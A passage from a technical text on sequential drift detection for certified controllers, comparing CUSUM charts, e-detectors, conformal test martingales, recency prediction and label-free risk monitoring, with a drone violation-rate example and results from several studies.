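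An operator who knows the service life can combine the two guarantees. Ten years of service is 36,500 flights, so an e-detector with b = 3.65 million has at most a 1% probability of a false alarm in that time. The estimated delay at a violation probability of 0.10 is then about 730 flights, whenever the drift begins. The scheme with starting values πₛ detects drift faster if it begins in the first few hundred flights, but more slowly if it begins later.

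The sampling rate matters just as much. A monitor that takes one independent observation per second makes 31.5 million a year, so γ = 10,000 would allow more than 3,000 false alarms a year. Limiting them to one a year requires γ = 31.5 million. The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so for a rise to 0.10 it would go from about 446 observations to 836, or from about 7 minutes to 14.

If the operator replays only some flights, the false-alarm allowance should depend on the number replayed. Ramdas covers this case with an "exposure clock", which counts samples instead of elapsed time. An operator who replays every fifth flight makes 730 observations a year and can lower b to 2,000 without exceeding 0.365 false alarms a year. The estimated delay is then 368 replayed flights, or 1,840 flights in total. The lower threshold offsets only a small part of the delay added by replaying fewer flights.

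### The shortest possible delay

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower bound on the delay of every detector with a given average run length. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution Q and an old one P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)), where the sum runs over all outcomes x.

This is the average amount by which one observation from Q raises the log-likelihood of Q relative to P. A certificate permits many old distributions, so the bound uses the smallest divergence to any of them, I(Q). For violation indicators, the permitted distributions are those with a violation probability of at most ε. The closest one to a new rate p > ε has a rate of exactly ε, so I equals the growth rate of log-evidence under the best bet:

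I = p · ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

For a rise to 0.10, I is 0.0207 per flight. If the operator could assume that the old rate was exactly 0.02, I would be 0.084, about four times as large.

The theorem concerns the average delay for the worst starting date, given that no false alarm has occurred before the drift. As γ grows, this delay is at least about

ln γ / I(Q).

The proof starts by dividing time into blocks of f flights. If the average run length is at least γ, then in some block the probability of a false alarm, given that none has occurred earlier, is at most f/γ. If this probability were higher than f/γ in every block, the alarm would come after fewer than γ/f blocks on average, or fewer than γ flights.

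If drift begins at the start of that block, it multiplies the probability of an alarm by at most eᶜ when we count only alarms for which the data in the block are at most eᶜ times as likely under Q as under P. The probability of such an alarm is therefore at most eᶜ · f/γ. Ram and Ramdas choose f slightly below ln γ / I and c slightly below ln γ, so this probability goes to zero as γ grows. The remaining alarms require log-evidence above c within f flights. This is also unlikely by the law of large numbers, because log-evidence grows by only about I per flight and c is large enough. The monitor therefore almost always raises no alarm during the block, and the average delay is at least about f.

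Ram and Ramdas also construct a detector that attains the bound. It is a weighted average of Shiryaev–Roberts sums with many different bets, and it works for independent observations between 0 and 1, such as violation indicators, whose mean should not exceed a known limit. As γ grows, the ratio of its delay to ln γ approaches 1/I for every new distribution with a mean above the limit. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* shows that in more general problems the attainable rate can be smaller than I, and that even when the two are equal, a single detector may be unable to attain this rate for all possible changes.

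### Stricter certificates are slower to refute

The table gives ln γ / I for γ = 10,000, together with the expected number of violations during that time.

| Certified level | New violation probability | Divergence per observation | First-order delay | Violations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00099 | 9,300 | 557 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.0038 | 2,450 | 171 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0207 | 446 | 45 |
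| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 66 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0039 | 2,350 | 47 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00039 | 23,800 | 48 |

In three of these rows, the violation probability doubles from the certified level. Detecting the doubling takes 45 to 48 violations in each case, but violations are much rarer under a strict certificate. At ten flights a day, 446 flights take about six weeks and 23,800 take six and a half years. A drone operator with a certified level of 0.001 could therefore fly for years at twice that level before detecting the change from the violation record.

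This applies to proportional increases. A rise of one percentage point is easier to detect under a strict certificate because it is a much larger relative change. The first-order delay is about 560 observations for a rise from 0.001 to 0.011, compared with 9,300 for a rise from 0.05 to 0.06. But an operator who asked for 0.001 presumably also cares about smaller rises, such as one to 0.002.

For a given certificate, the detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the excess over the certified level. Doubling the excess from 0.01 to 0.02 makes detection almost four times as fast.

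### A calibrated chart for the running example

ln γ / I is a limiting result, and at γ = 10,000 it can be far from the actual delay. The proof shows one reason. The false-alarm probability in the critical block is f/γ, not 1/γ, and with f in the hundreds the difference is considerable. A detector tuned to the right violation rate can therefore be faster than the formula suggests, while one that has to learn the rate is usually slower. In a simulation by Saha and Ramdas, yes-or-no data had a rate of 0.5 instead of the tested 0.3. Their adaptive test took a median of 153 observations to reach evidence of 10⁵, which is 16% above the formula. At a threshold of 10²⁰ it was still 7% above.

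If flights are independent, the operator can calculate the average run length of a CUSUM exactly. The calculation is easiest with whole-number scores. In the running example, a violation raises the logarithmic CUSUM about 13 times as much as a clean flight lowers it. The whole-number version therefore adds 13 points for each violation and subtracts one for each clean flight, never going below zero. The alarm sounds at 95 points.

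The score is then a Markov chain, meaning that its next value depends only on its current value and the next flight. If m(w) is the expected number of flights until the alarm from score w, and p is the violation probability, then

m(w) = 1 + p · m(w + 13) + (1 − p) · m(max(w − 1, 0)),

with m = 0 for scores of 95 or more. These are 95 linear equations, which a computer solves instantly. Brook and Evans introduced this approach in 1972, and it also gives the full distribution of the run length. Starting from a score of zero, the results are:

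| Violation probability | Average number of flights until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 100 million |
| 0.05 | 10,500 |
| 0.06 | 2,300 |
| 0.07 | 850 |
| 0.10 | 205 |
| 0.20 | 53 |

The alarm score of 95 corresponds to a CUSUM threshold of only about 134. With the simulation-free threshold of 10,000, CUSUM takes about 410 flights to detect a rise in the violation probability to 0.10, so assuming independence cuts the delay in half. False alarms are practically absent as long as the violation probability stays near 0.02. The average run length of 10,500 is for the worst permitted case, a controller whose violation probability is exactly at the certified level.

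In the row for 0.06, the average of 2,300 flights is much lower than the first-order 9,300, but the chart has about a 20% probability of raising an alarm within 2,300 flights even at exactly 0.05. An alarm after that many flights is therefore weak evidence that the certificate has failed.

### Gradual drift

The theory above assumes that the violation probability jumps to a new value and stays there. Liu and colleagues note that their delay bounds do not directly cover gradual or recurring changes, although their simulations include gradual drift.

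Suppose the calibrated chart monitors a violation probability that rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.10 over 10,000 flights. The certificate becomes false at flight 3,750, when the probability passes 0.05. Because the rise is so slow, the probability of an alarm on a given flight is roughly one divided by the average number of flights to an alarm if the violation probability stayed at its current value. Adding up these probabilities suggests that the chart will have raised an alarm in half of all runs about 2,000 flights after the certificate becomes false, when the violation probability is about 0.066.

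Detecting the gradual drift takes 2,000 flights, about ten times the 205 flights needed after a sudden jump to 0.10. The operator sees about 16 violations more than the certified level allows during the longer delay and about 10 more during the shorter one, so the harm is only about 1.6 times as large. For gradual drift, the number of excess violations is therefore a better measure of a monitor than the delay in flights.

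Betting on a smaller rise would speed up detection here but delay detection of large jumps. Averaging several bets, as described earlier, is a reasonable compromise if the operator expects both wear and sudden faults.

### Brief excursions and windows

Temporary drift can end before enough evidence has accumulated for an alarm. During the 200-flight contract with heavy loads, the violation probability is 0.10. The calibrated chart raises an alarm during the contract somewhat more than half the time. CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 does so only about one time in ten, because it generally needs 27 violations in the 200 flights and the expected number is 20. After the contract, the calibrated chart's score falls by an average of 0.72 points per flight, so even a score of 80 falls to zero within about 110 flights.

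When the operator knows the dates in advance, as with a contract, they don't need to search over all possible starting dates. A separate betting test that begins on the first day can use a threshold of 20, which allows a 5% probability of a false alarm. At the average growth rate, it reaches this threshold after about 145 flights.

Some monitors count violations in a window of recent flights. The window limits how much old data can hide a new problem, but it also limits how much evidence the monitor can collect. For example, a monitor that alarms at six violations in the last 21 flights has an average run length of about 11,000 flights at a violation probability of 0.05, similar to that of the calibrated chart. It takes roughly 470 flights to detect a rise to 0.10, compared with 205 for the chart, and 4,400 flights to detect a rise to 0.06, compared with 2,300 for the chart.

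A long window suits small, lasting increases but is slow to detect large ones. An alarm at 65 violations in the last 1,000 flights also has an average run length of about 11,000. After a jump from 0.02 to 0.20, however, the count takes about 250 flights to rise from 20 to 65, while the calibrated chart needs 53 flights to raise an alarm. Shin and colleagues point out that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which the operator does not know. CUSUM does not need a window length because its restarts set the starting point from the data, although the operator still has to choose the bets.

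### A guardrail monitor that reacted too slowly

The monitor in *Available Guardrails* had too little data for the drift it was supposed to detect. It caught a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The experiment used classifiers that sorted user requests by intent and could decline to answer. It kept the input distribution fixed and turned a fraction of the correct, high-confidence answers into errors, so the drift was detectable only from the outcomes.

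The monitor checked two signals at 40 checkpoints and obtained the correct answer for 5% of the traffic. The study concludes that such monitoring reacts too slowly to protect traffic the system has already served.

The monitor's design explains much of this. It used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm probability equally among all 80 tests and so raises the log-evidence needed for an alarm by ln 80 ≈ 4.4. If the 2,000 probes include unlabelled traffic, only about 100 of them had labels. For a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5%, 100 labels provide an expected log-evidence of just 0.57. A sequential test would avoid most of the correction, but it could not make up for the missing labels.

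After a 5% shift, recalibrating with new labels restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, but the classifiers then answered only about half of the requests. After a 10% shift, no recalibrated classifier earned a certificate.

### Setting the threshold

The operator should first decide on the smallest drift that matters. Monitoring for every rise above 0.05 is unrealistic because the delay grows without limit as the new rate approaches 0.05. In the running example, a rise to 0.06 means one more violation per 100 flights than the certificate allows, and the operator may decide to tolerate this until the next scheduled review. If a rise to 0.10 is unacceptable, the bet should be tuned to 0.10. If the expected delay is then longer than the operator can accept, changing the threshold will not help much, and the operator needs more observations per day or a more informative signal.

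The next step is to put a price on both errors. Let a false alarm cost as much as F violations, let the operator make n flights a year, and let harmful drift to a rate p occur ρ times a year. With the first-order delay, the expected yearly cost in violations is

(n/γ) · F + ρ · (p − ε) · ln γ / I.

The first term counts false alarms, and the second counts the violations in excess of the certified level before detection. The cost is lowest at

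γ = n · F · I / (ρ · (p − ε)).

For example, suppose a false alarm is as bad as five violations and harmful drift to 0.10 occurs once every two years. At 3,650 flights a year, the best γ is about 15,000, and the expected loss is equivalent to 12.9 violations a year. A γ ten times too large raises the loss to 14.5, and a γ ten times too small raises it to 21. Choosing γ too large is therefore better than choosing it too small when the relative harm of false alarms and violations is uncertain, as it usually is.

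The simplest way to reach the chosen γ is to use an e-detector with b = γ. An operator who trusts the independence assumption can instead set the CUSUM threshold with the Markov-chain calculation. In the calibrated chart, raising the alarm score from 95 to 102 increases the average run length at 0.05 to about 15,000 and adds only about 18 flights to the delay at 0.10.

The operator should then test the threshold on data that resemble real operation. If violations cluster as in the earlier example, where one violation follows another with probability 0.5 but the long-run rate is still 0.02, the average run length of the chart with an alarm score of 95 falls from about 100 million flights to roughly 5,000. That is below the intended 10,000, even though the long-run rate is well within the certificate. Simulating operation by resampling long blocks of archived flights would reveal this problem,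 but drawing single flights at random would not.

Such a simulation needs many runs, because the standard deviation of run lengths is about equal to their mean. With 400 runs, the standard error of the average run length is about 5% of that average. For γ = 10,000, this requires simulating around four million flights. The operator should set the violation probability in the simulation to exactly 0.05, where false alarms are most frequent, and record both the average run length and how many runs end within the first few hundred flights. The operator can then estimate detection delays from a second set of runs, with a sudden jump, a slow rise and a brief excursion added to the data.

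## Watching disturbances when violations are rare or unseen

At a certified level of 0.001, it takes about 23,800 flights to detect that the violation probability has doubled to 0.002, because almost every flight is free of violations. The operator can also log measurements that differ on every flight, such as gust strength, the error between the predicted and actual path, and the margin, which is the smallest distance to the edge of the permitted corridor during a flight. These can change long before violations become frequent. The prediction error also responds to faults that a replay of the wind would not reveal, such as a weakening motor.

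*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but holds until it falls out. The success rate stays perfect until the failure, so only a measurement of the looseness could give a warning.

### A margin that shrinks before violations appear

Suppose the drone's margin follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1.03 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A negative margin is a violation, so the violation probability is 0.02. To monitor the mean, the operator converts each margin Xₙ into Zₙ = (1.03 − Xₙ)/0.5, the number of standard deviations by which it falls short of the mean, and runs a CUSUM:

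Wₙ = max(Wₙ₋₁ + δZₙ − δ²/2, 0),

where δ is the suspected drop in the mean, in standard deviations. The table gives first-order delays for a threshold of ln 10,000, with each CUSUM tuned to the drop or rise in question.

| New mean margin | Violation probability | Flights to alarm, margin | Flights to alarm, violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 m | 0.036 | 272 | – |
| 0.82 m | 0.05 | 104 | – |
| 0.64 m | 0.10 | 30 | 446 |

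The advantage is greatest under strict certificates. If the certified level is 0.001 and the violation probability rises from 0.0004 to 0.002, a normally distributed margin shifts by about 0.47 standard deviations. The margin CUSUM detects this shift in about 82 flights.

Now suppose wear reduces the mean margin steadily from 1.03 to 0.64 metres over 10,000 flights. The certificate becomes false around flight 5,300. A CUSUM on the margin, tuned to a drop of 0.2 metres, reaches its threshold by about flight 3,300, when the violation probability is still only 0.036. The calibrated violation chart from the previous section would typically raise an alarm around flight 7,300. The CUSUM therefore warns the operator while the certificate is still true, about 2,000 flights before it becomes false.

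An operator who trusts the normal distribution could also test whether the mean margin has fallen below 0.82 metres, and would detect a fall to 0.64 metres in about 140 flights. But the link between a mean of 0.82 metres and a violation probability of 0.05 depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, where there are few data. The risk can also rise while the mean stays the same. If gustier weather raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.8 metres, the violation probability rises to 0.10. A second CUSUM on the variance would detect this in about 30 flights. For each flight, it adds Zₙ²(1 − 1/r²)/2 − ln r, where r is the suspected ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one, here 1.6.

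These delays also require the operator to know the original mean. Saha and Ramdas remove this requirement for independent data with a known limit on their spread. For each candidate mean, their detector sums, over all possible starting dates, the evidence that the data since that date have a different mean. It raises an alarm only when this sum reaches γ for every candidate, which guarantees an average run length of at least γ. If the safe period is long enough to estimate the original mean accurately, the delay approaches that of an operator who knew it.

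### From ranks to bets

Conformal test martingales need no model of the disturbances. They assume only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution.

The operator first gives each flight a score, such as its strongest gust, and ranks the new score among all n scores so far, including its own. The rank becomes a p-value:

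pₙ = (number of larger scores + u · number of equal scores)/n,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. They are also independent of one another. An unusually strong gust gives a p-value near 0.

The operator then bets on the p-values. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the factor 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the factor is 1.5 for the smallest p-values and 0.5 for the largest, and it averages 1 over uniform p-values. The product of these factors is a test martingale. If the alarm sounds when the product reaches 100, Ville's inequality limits the chance of it ever sounding while the data remain exchangeable to at most 1%.

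The 1,000 design scenarios can serve as the initial comparison set for gust strength, but not for the margin, because by construction none of them has a negative margin, while about 2% of new flights do even without drift. To compare margins, the operator needs archived records that were not used in the design.

Suppose the operator has such records and ranks the margins, giving small margins small p-values. If the mean falls to 0.64 metres, the bet ε = −1 gains about 0.16 in log-evidence per flight, so a test started on that day reaches evidence of 100 in about 28 flights. The same bet loses 0.045 per flight during a safe period. If 1,000 safe flights come before the drop, the test needs about 280 additional flights after it to make up the loss.

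Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that this loss can make the delay grow in proportion to the safe period. In one of their examples, the delay is almost always at least 9% of that period. Earlier conformal versions of CUSUM only partly solved the problem. They divided the current value of a single martingale by its value at an earlier time, which is not a true restart if the martingale mixes several bets. By that earlier time, most of the wealth has shifted to whichever bet lost least during the safe period, and that bet may point in the wrong direction.

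Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead start a new martingale at every observation, each with the original mix of bets. If the starting values are equal, the scheme has the same false-alarm guarantees as any other e-detector. If they add up to at most 1, it limits the lifetime false-alarm probability. In simulations of the lifetime version, where the mean of normal data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted method detected the latest changes about 350 times faster than the ordinary martingale.

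Conformal evidence also weakens over time, because flights after the change join the comparison set and eventually make the new conditions look normal. Evidence against the certified level does not weaken this way, because that level is fixed at 0.05. A large store of old records slows the weakening. With 1,000 old records, the new flights make up half the set only after another 1,000 flights.

### Adjusting for harmless shifts

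An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any change in the scores. Prinster and colleagues showed this with a model that predicted medical spending as an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After 500 test points, they changed the mix of people in the data. The intervals then contained the true value more often, but the martingale still raised an alarm.

They remedy this by weighting the ranks. Each stored record gets a weight proportional to how much more common its conditions are now than originally, and the p-value becomes the total weight of the records with larger scores, with the same random tie-breaking. For the drone, the conditions could be the forecast wind and the score the path error. In a windy season, windy records would count for more, so larger path errors would be unsurprising, but larger errors at the same wind speed would still count as evidence.

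In the medical example, the weighted martingale raised no alarm. In a test on images, it raised none under a slight increase in brightness that set off the ordinary martingale, but it did raise one under severe brightening. A second martingale that tracks only the conditions helps identify the cause of an alarm. If both raise alarms, the conditions have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. If only the weighted one does, the relation between conditions and outcomes has probably changed.

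The usual false-alarm guarantee applies only if the weights are exactly right. A classifier estimates them from the data, so an alarm can also result from a poor estimate. The first four versions of the paper omitted the condition that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Without this condition, the p-values might not be independent. The experiments satisfy it, so their results stand.

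Prinster and colleagues also compared detection speeds on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, the weighted martingale had mean delays of 116, 190 and 173 observations, while the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the error rate, took 537, 603 and 803. When the target was instead an average run length of 20,000, the delays were much closer, at 102, 156 and 143 for the martingale approach and 111, 154 and 193 for the other. The martingale is faster partly because it only has to detect some change in the scores, which is easier than establishing that the error rate has gone up.

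### Telling recent data from old

The operator can also use a two-sample test to check whether recent disturbances and the stored design scenarios come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. The maximum mean discrepancy is a kernel method that can compare many variables at once. Both are usually applied to a fixed-size window, so false alarms accumulate when the operator repeats them as data arrive, as described earlier for the binomial test.

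Recency prediction is a two-sample test that the operator can run continuously. After each episode, Luo and colleagues pair the new record with one from a held-back set of old records, shuffle the two, and have a neural network guess which is newer. If nothing has changed, no network can be right more than half the time on average. A correct guess multiplies the evidence of drift by 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. An alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 100, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%. The network then trains on the new record, so it can learn to recognise new kinds of drift.

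The method requires episodes that are exchangeable when there is no drift. Images within an episode resemble one another, so Luo and colleagues take only one from each episode. Each guess must also have a 50% chance of being right given all earlier guesses. The safest way to ensure this is to use each held-back record only once.

They tested the method in a flight simulator, where an aircraft steered along a runway by camera as day turned to night. Over 100 trials, the alarm came after 14.5 episodes on average, close to the minimum of 13, which is the number of correct guesses in a row needed to reach the alarm threshold of 100. A conformal martingale based on distances between images took 161 episodes and missed the change in 34 trials. With features from a pretrained network, it took 37 episodes and missed the change in one trial. In 300 trials without any shift, recency prediction raised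 two false alarms.

In a hardware experiment, a floating robot had to dock at a visual target, and the experimenters covered a little more of the target after each episode. Recency prediction raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure.

These were large visual changes. With factors of 1.46 and 0.54, the evidence grows only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, so a subtle drift could go unnoticed indefinitely. Averaging several bets, as with violations, would reduce this risk.

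### Coverage bounds

Another signal is how often a learned component is confident. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) takes this signal from selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. The share of inputs it answers is called its coverage. The method uses a sample of the original data to compute a binomial lower bound on coverage at each of ten thresholds. If coverage in a recent window falls below these bounds, the inputs have probably changed.

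Each bound holds with probability at least 99% if the original sample was drawn independently from one distribution. The alarm decision is less rigorous because it uses a t-test on the shortfalls. The test relies on a normal approximation and applies to one window at a time, so the probability of a false alarm over a long deployment has no stated limit.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues added noise, rotations, adversarial changes and other distortions to photographs. They measured how often a detector gives a shifted window a higher score than an unshifted one, where guessing would achieve 50%. The table shows the results for one image classifier. The two-sample tests in the table are the versions based on the classifier's output probabilities.

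| Images in window | Coverage bounds | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 61% | 54% |
| 50 | 95% | 87% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The coverage method also needs to store only ten thresholds and their bounds. With a million original images, a check took half a millisecond, compared with 97 seconds for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This could matter on a small onboard computer. But coverage would not fall if drift left the classifier confidently wrong.

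### Estimating violations that nobody observed

Sometimes the operator cannot tell whether a flight violated the constraint, because the outcome arrives months later or a replay would take too many resources. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing outcomes with predictions. They train a second model to estimate the errors of the first, and use labelled data to set the threshold above which they flag an estimate. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they mostly rank large errors above small ones.

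In terms of violations, the argument is that

violation probability ≥ P(flag) − P(flag without a violation).

The operator can observe the flag rate in operation, but not the rate of false flags. Amoukou and colleagues assume that the average rate of false flags in operation never exceeds the rate in the labelled data. Subtracting the labelled-data rate from the observed flag rate then gives a valid lower bound on the rate of true flags, and a confidence sequence accounts for chance.

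For example, suppose the estimator flags 2.5% of flights at deployment, including false flags on 1% of all flights. If drift raises the flag rate to 8%, the violation probability appears to be at least 7% after subtracting the original 1%, which is above the certified 5%. But if the drift is mainly gusts that the estimator wrongly treats as dangerous, false flags might have risen to 5% of flights, and the flagged violations would amount to only 3%.

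Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on their own data, and it held in about half of the cases. In the others, the excess was often below 0.01. An excess of 0.01 may be tolerable for a model with a high error rate, but it is a fifth of a certified level of 0.05 and ten times a level of 0.001.

On four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting the estimated errors directly into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas detected 67% of harmful shifts, with 41% of alarms false. On census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, with 2% of alarms false. The method's figures come from a more sensitive variant, which guarantees only that alarms reflect a rise in flagged errors. The variant that tests the full rate of large errors detected none of the shifts in the housing data.

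*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) weakens the assumption. Missed violations make the bound too low, so they can offset additional false flags. The average rate of false flags therefore only has to stay at or below the old rate plus the average rate of missed violations. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty as the estimate and study models that keep adapting to new data. When they added increasing noise to images, the original assumption failed for classification errors while the weaker one held. Under the strongest noise, however, the weaker assumption failed persistently for a model that did not adapt. This is a concern for certificates because a certified controller stays fixed. Checking either assumption requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace.

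A small number of true outcomes removes the need for such an assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk at each step as

η · (mean predicted loss, unlabelled data) + mean of (true loss − η · predicted loss), labelled data.

The second term corrects the bias of the predictions, so the estimate is right on average however bad they are. The operator may choose η, the weight on the predictions, from past data. The labelled cases must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, which random selection ensures. A drone operator could compute a quick score for every flight and run the full replay on a random few.

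The gain was moderate. In an experiment with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, and a permitted false-alarm probability of 25%, the average risk passed its limit at step 600. The method of Zhang and colleagues raised an alarm around step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. A monitor without labels, based on the method of Schirmer and colleagues, raised no alarm during the experiment. The gain was larger with better predictions. When a language model answered questions and other models supplied the predicted labels, the mean alarm time was step 509 with the weakest of these models and step 450 with the strongest.

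### Warnings and verdicts

The main objection to disturbance monitors is that they test whether the disturbances have changed, not whether the certificate still holds. They raise alarms under harmless drift, as in the medical example, and can miss harmful drift in an unmonitored variable. For example, a gust monitor will not detect a heavier payload. A badly chosen score can also hide a change in a monitored variable. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing the data to a score never increases the divergence between old and new conditions, and that only scores equivalent to the likelihood ratio preserve all of it.

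An operator can avoid some benign alarms by betting only on small p-values, so that a drop in the wind rarely triggers one. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which monitors pretrained models for tabular data, requires both a detected shift and a high score on a separate measure of harm. When nothing has changed, the combined false-alarm rate is at most the smaller of the two individual rates. The second condition can only remove alarms, so the monitor still misses harm that occurs without a detectable shift. The paper describes such cases as possible but rare in practice, which is little reassurance to an operator whose certificate covers exactly those cases.

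It is better to use these monitors as warnings that start data collection, and to decide whether the certificate still holds by testing the violation probability. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the documentation of a software package for conformal monitoring, similarly describes an alarm as evidence of a change in distribution and the response as a separate design choice.

For example, an operator who replays every fifth flight needs about 1,840 flights to detect a rise in the violation probability to 0.10. Suppose a CUSUM on the margins in the flight log gives a warning after 30 flights, and the operator then replays every flight and starts a new betting test of the certified level. At the average growth rate, the new test reaches 100 after another 223 flights, or about 250 in total. The new test must use only flights after the warning, so that each warning adds at most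 a 1% chance of a false verdict, however unreliable the warnings are. Ten warnings under benign drift would then add at most 10%. The operator should also keep the slower test running in the background, because it is the only protection against drift that produces no warning.

An operator who already replays every flight gains less from this arrangement, because the calibrated violation chart needs only about 205 flights. Under very strict certificates, the arrangement fails because confirmation takes too many flights. At a certified level of 0.001, a test started by a warning would still need about 11,900 flights to confirm a violation probability of 0.002. The operator would have to act on the warning alone or find a faster source of evidence, such as simulated flights under the new conditions.

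## Monitors for learned controllers and how they performed

Three studies from October 2026 tested betting monitors on simulated systems, but none monitored a scenario certificate. Two monitored supermartingale or barrier certificates, which guarantee properties such as safety using a function of the system's state whose expected value must not rise. The third tested how often a robot's model error exceeds a given margin, which is much closer to testing a bound on violation frequency.

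### Certificates based on expected change

A supermartingale certificate is a function f that assigns a number to each state of the system. From every state in a given region, the expected change in f over the next step must not exceed a set limit, often zero or negative. For example, if f is the distance to a target and falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average, the system will reach the target with probability 1.

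A barrier certificate B uses the same idea to bound the probability that a system leaves a safe set. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and does not rise in expectation from any state inside it. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is then at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. For example, a drone that starts every flight with B(x₀) = 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of leaving its corridor on each flight.

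This is the same kind of guarantee as a certified level of 5%, but a monitor can check it at every step. A ten-minute flight recorded once per second gives 600 observations of B but only one violation indicator. Dependence between observations is also less of a problem, because a barrier certificate is already a condition on the next step given the current state.

A scenario design does not produce a function B, so the engineer would have to construct one separately. The condition on B is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so it can fail while violations remain rare.

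The betting test itself carries over directly. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, convert each step into a score:

W = (change in f − allowed change) / loss bound.

The monitor fixes the loss bound before the step, at a value large enough that W cannot fall below −1. It then multiplies its evidence by 1 + λW, where the stake λ lies between 0 and 1. While the certificate holds, the expected value of W is at most zero, as the betting test requires.

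To apply this to a scenario certificate, the operator can replace the change in f with the violation indicator and set both the allowed change and the loss bound to ε. With ε = 0.05, a violation scores 19 and a clean flight scores −1. A stake of 0.053 then gives the factors of 2 and 0.947 from the running example.

### A broken bound as a sign of a new environment

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) used violations of a performance bound to detect environments unfamiliar to a robot. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory and limits a learned policy's expected cost in new environments drawn from the training distribution. Like a scenario certificate, it holds with a chosen confidence over the training sample, whatever the distribution. If the cost is 1 for a failed attempt and 0 for a successful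 one, the bound limits the probability of failure. These similarities make the work a closer precedent for monitoring a scenario certificate than the two newer studies of barrier and supermartingale certificates.

In one experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp mugs from 500 simulated examples, with a certified failure probability of at most 10% at 99% confidence. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the monitor raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. When they spread the mugs over a larger area, it raised an alarm once the range of positions reached 0.4 metres in simulation and 0.5 metres on the real arm.

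If the average cost over n new attempts exceeds the bound by τ, the p-value is at most exp(−2nτ²), provided the bound was correct. This test is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, but the researchers calculated the result after every bowl. It also allows for the largest possible variance, which makes it slow when failures are rare. If a drone violated its constraint on exactly 10% of flights against a certified 5%, the p-value bound would take 921 flights to reach 0.01, compared with about 223 for the betting test.

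Farid and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which looks for evidence that performance is no worse than in training. If neither test is conclusive, the monitor reports "unknown". In simulations of a drone avoiding obstacles, this happened mainly when performance was close to that in training. Two other detectors, based on the neural network's outputs, found harmful changes about as well but also reacted to changes that did not affect the task.

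In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) varied gravity and the length and mass of a pole that a neural network balanced on a moving cart. Many of these changes produced movements that would have been very unlikely in training, but the system stayed within its safety limits.

### The hill robot

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate their scores with a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 closer or, with probability 25%, slips 0.01 further away. The distance therefore falls by 0.005 per step on average, and the certificate requires this decrease. A hill between distances 7 and 3 can make the robot slip more often, most of all at distance 5. Any increase in the slip probability breaks the certificate on the hill, even if the robot still makes progress.

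In this example, the score is 0.75 after a slip and −0.25 after a forward step. The monitor is therefore the same as a betting test of the claim that the slip probability is at most 25%.

These scores use the known step size. Poor bounds do not cause false alarms, but they can make a monitor nearly useless. Without the step size, the only known limit would be that the distance cannot fall below zero, so the monitor would have to use the current distance as its loss bound. It might also use a cruder limit of zero in place of the required decrease. At distance 5, the scores would then be 0.002 and −0.002, and a slip could multiply the evidence by at most 1.002, compared with 1.75 for the better scores. Betting would also not increase the evidence on average unless the robot slipped more than half the time.

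### Parallel accounts

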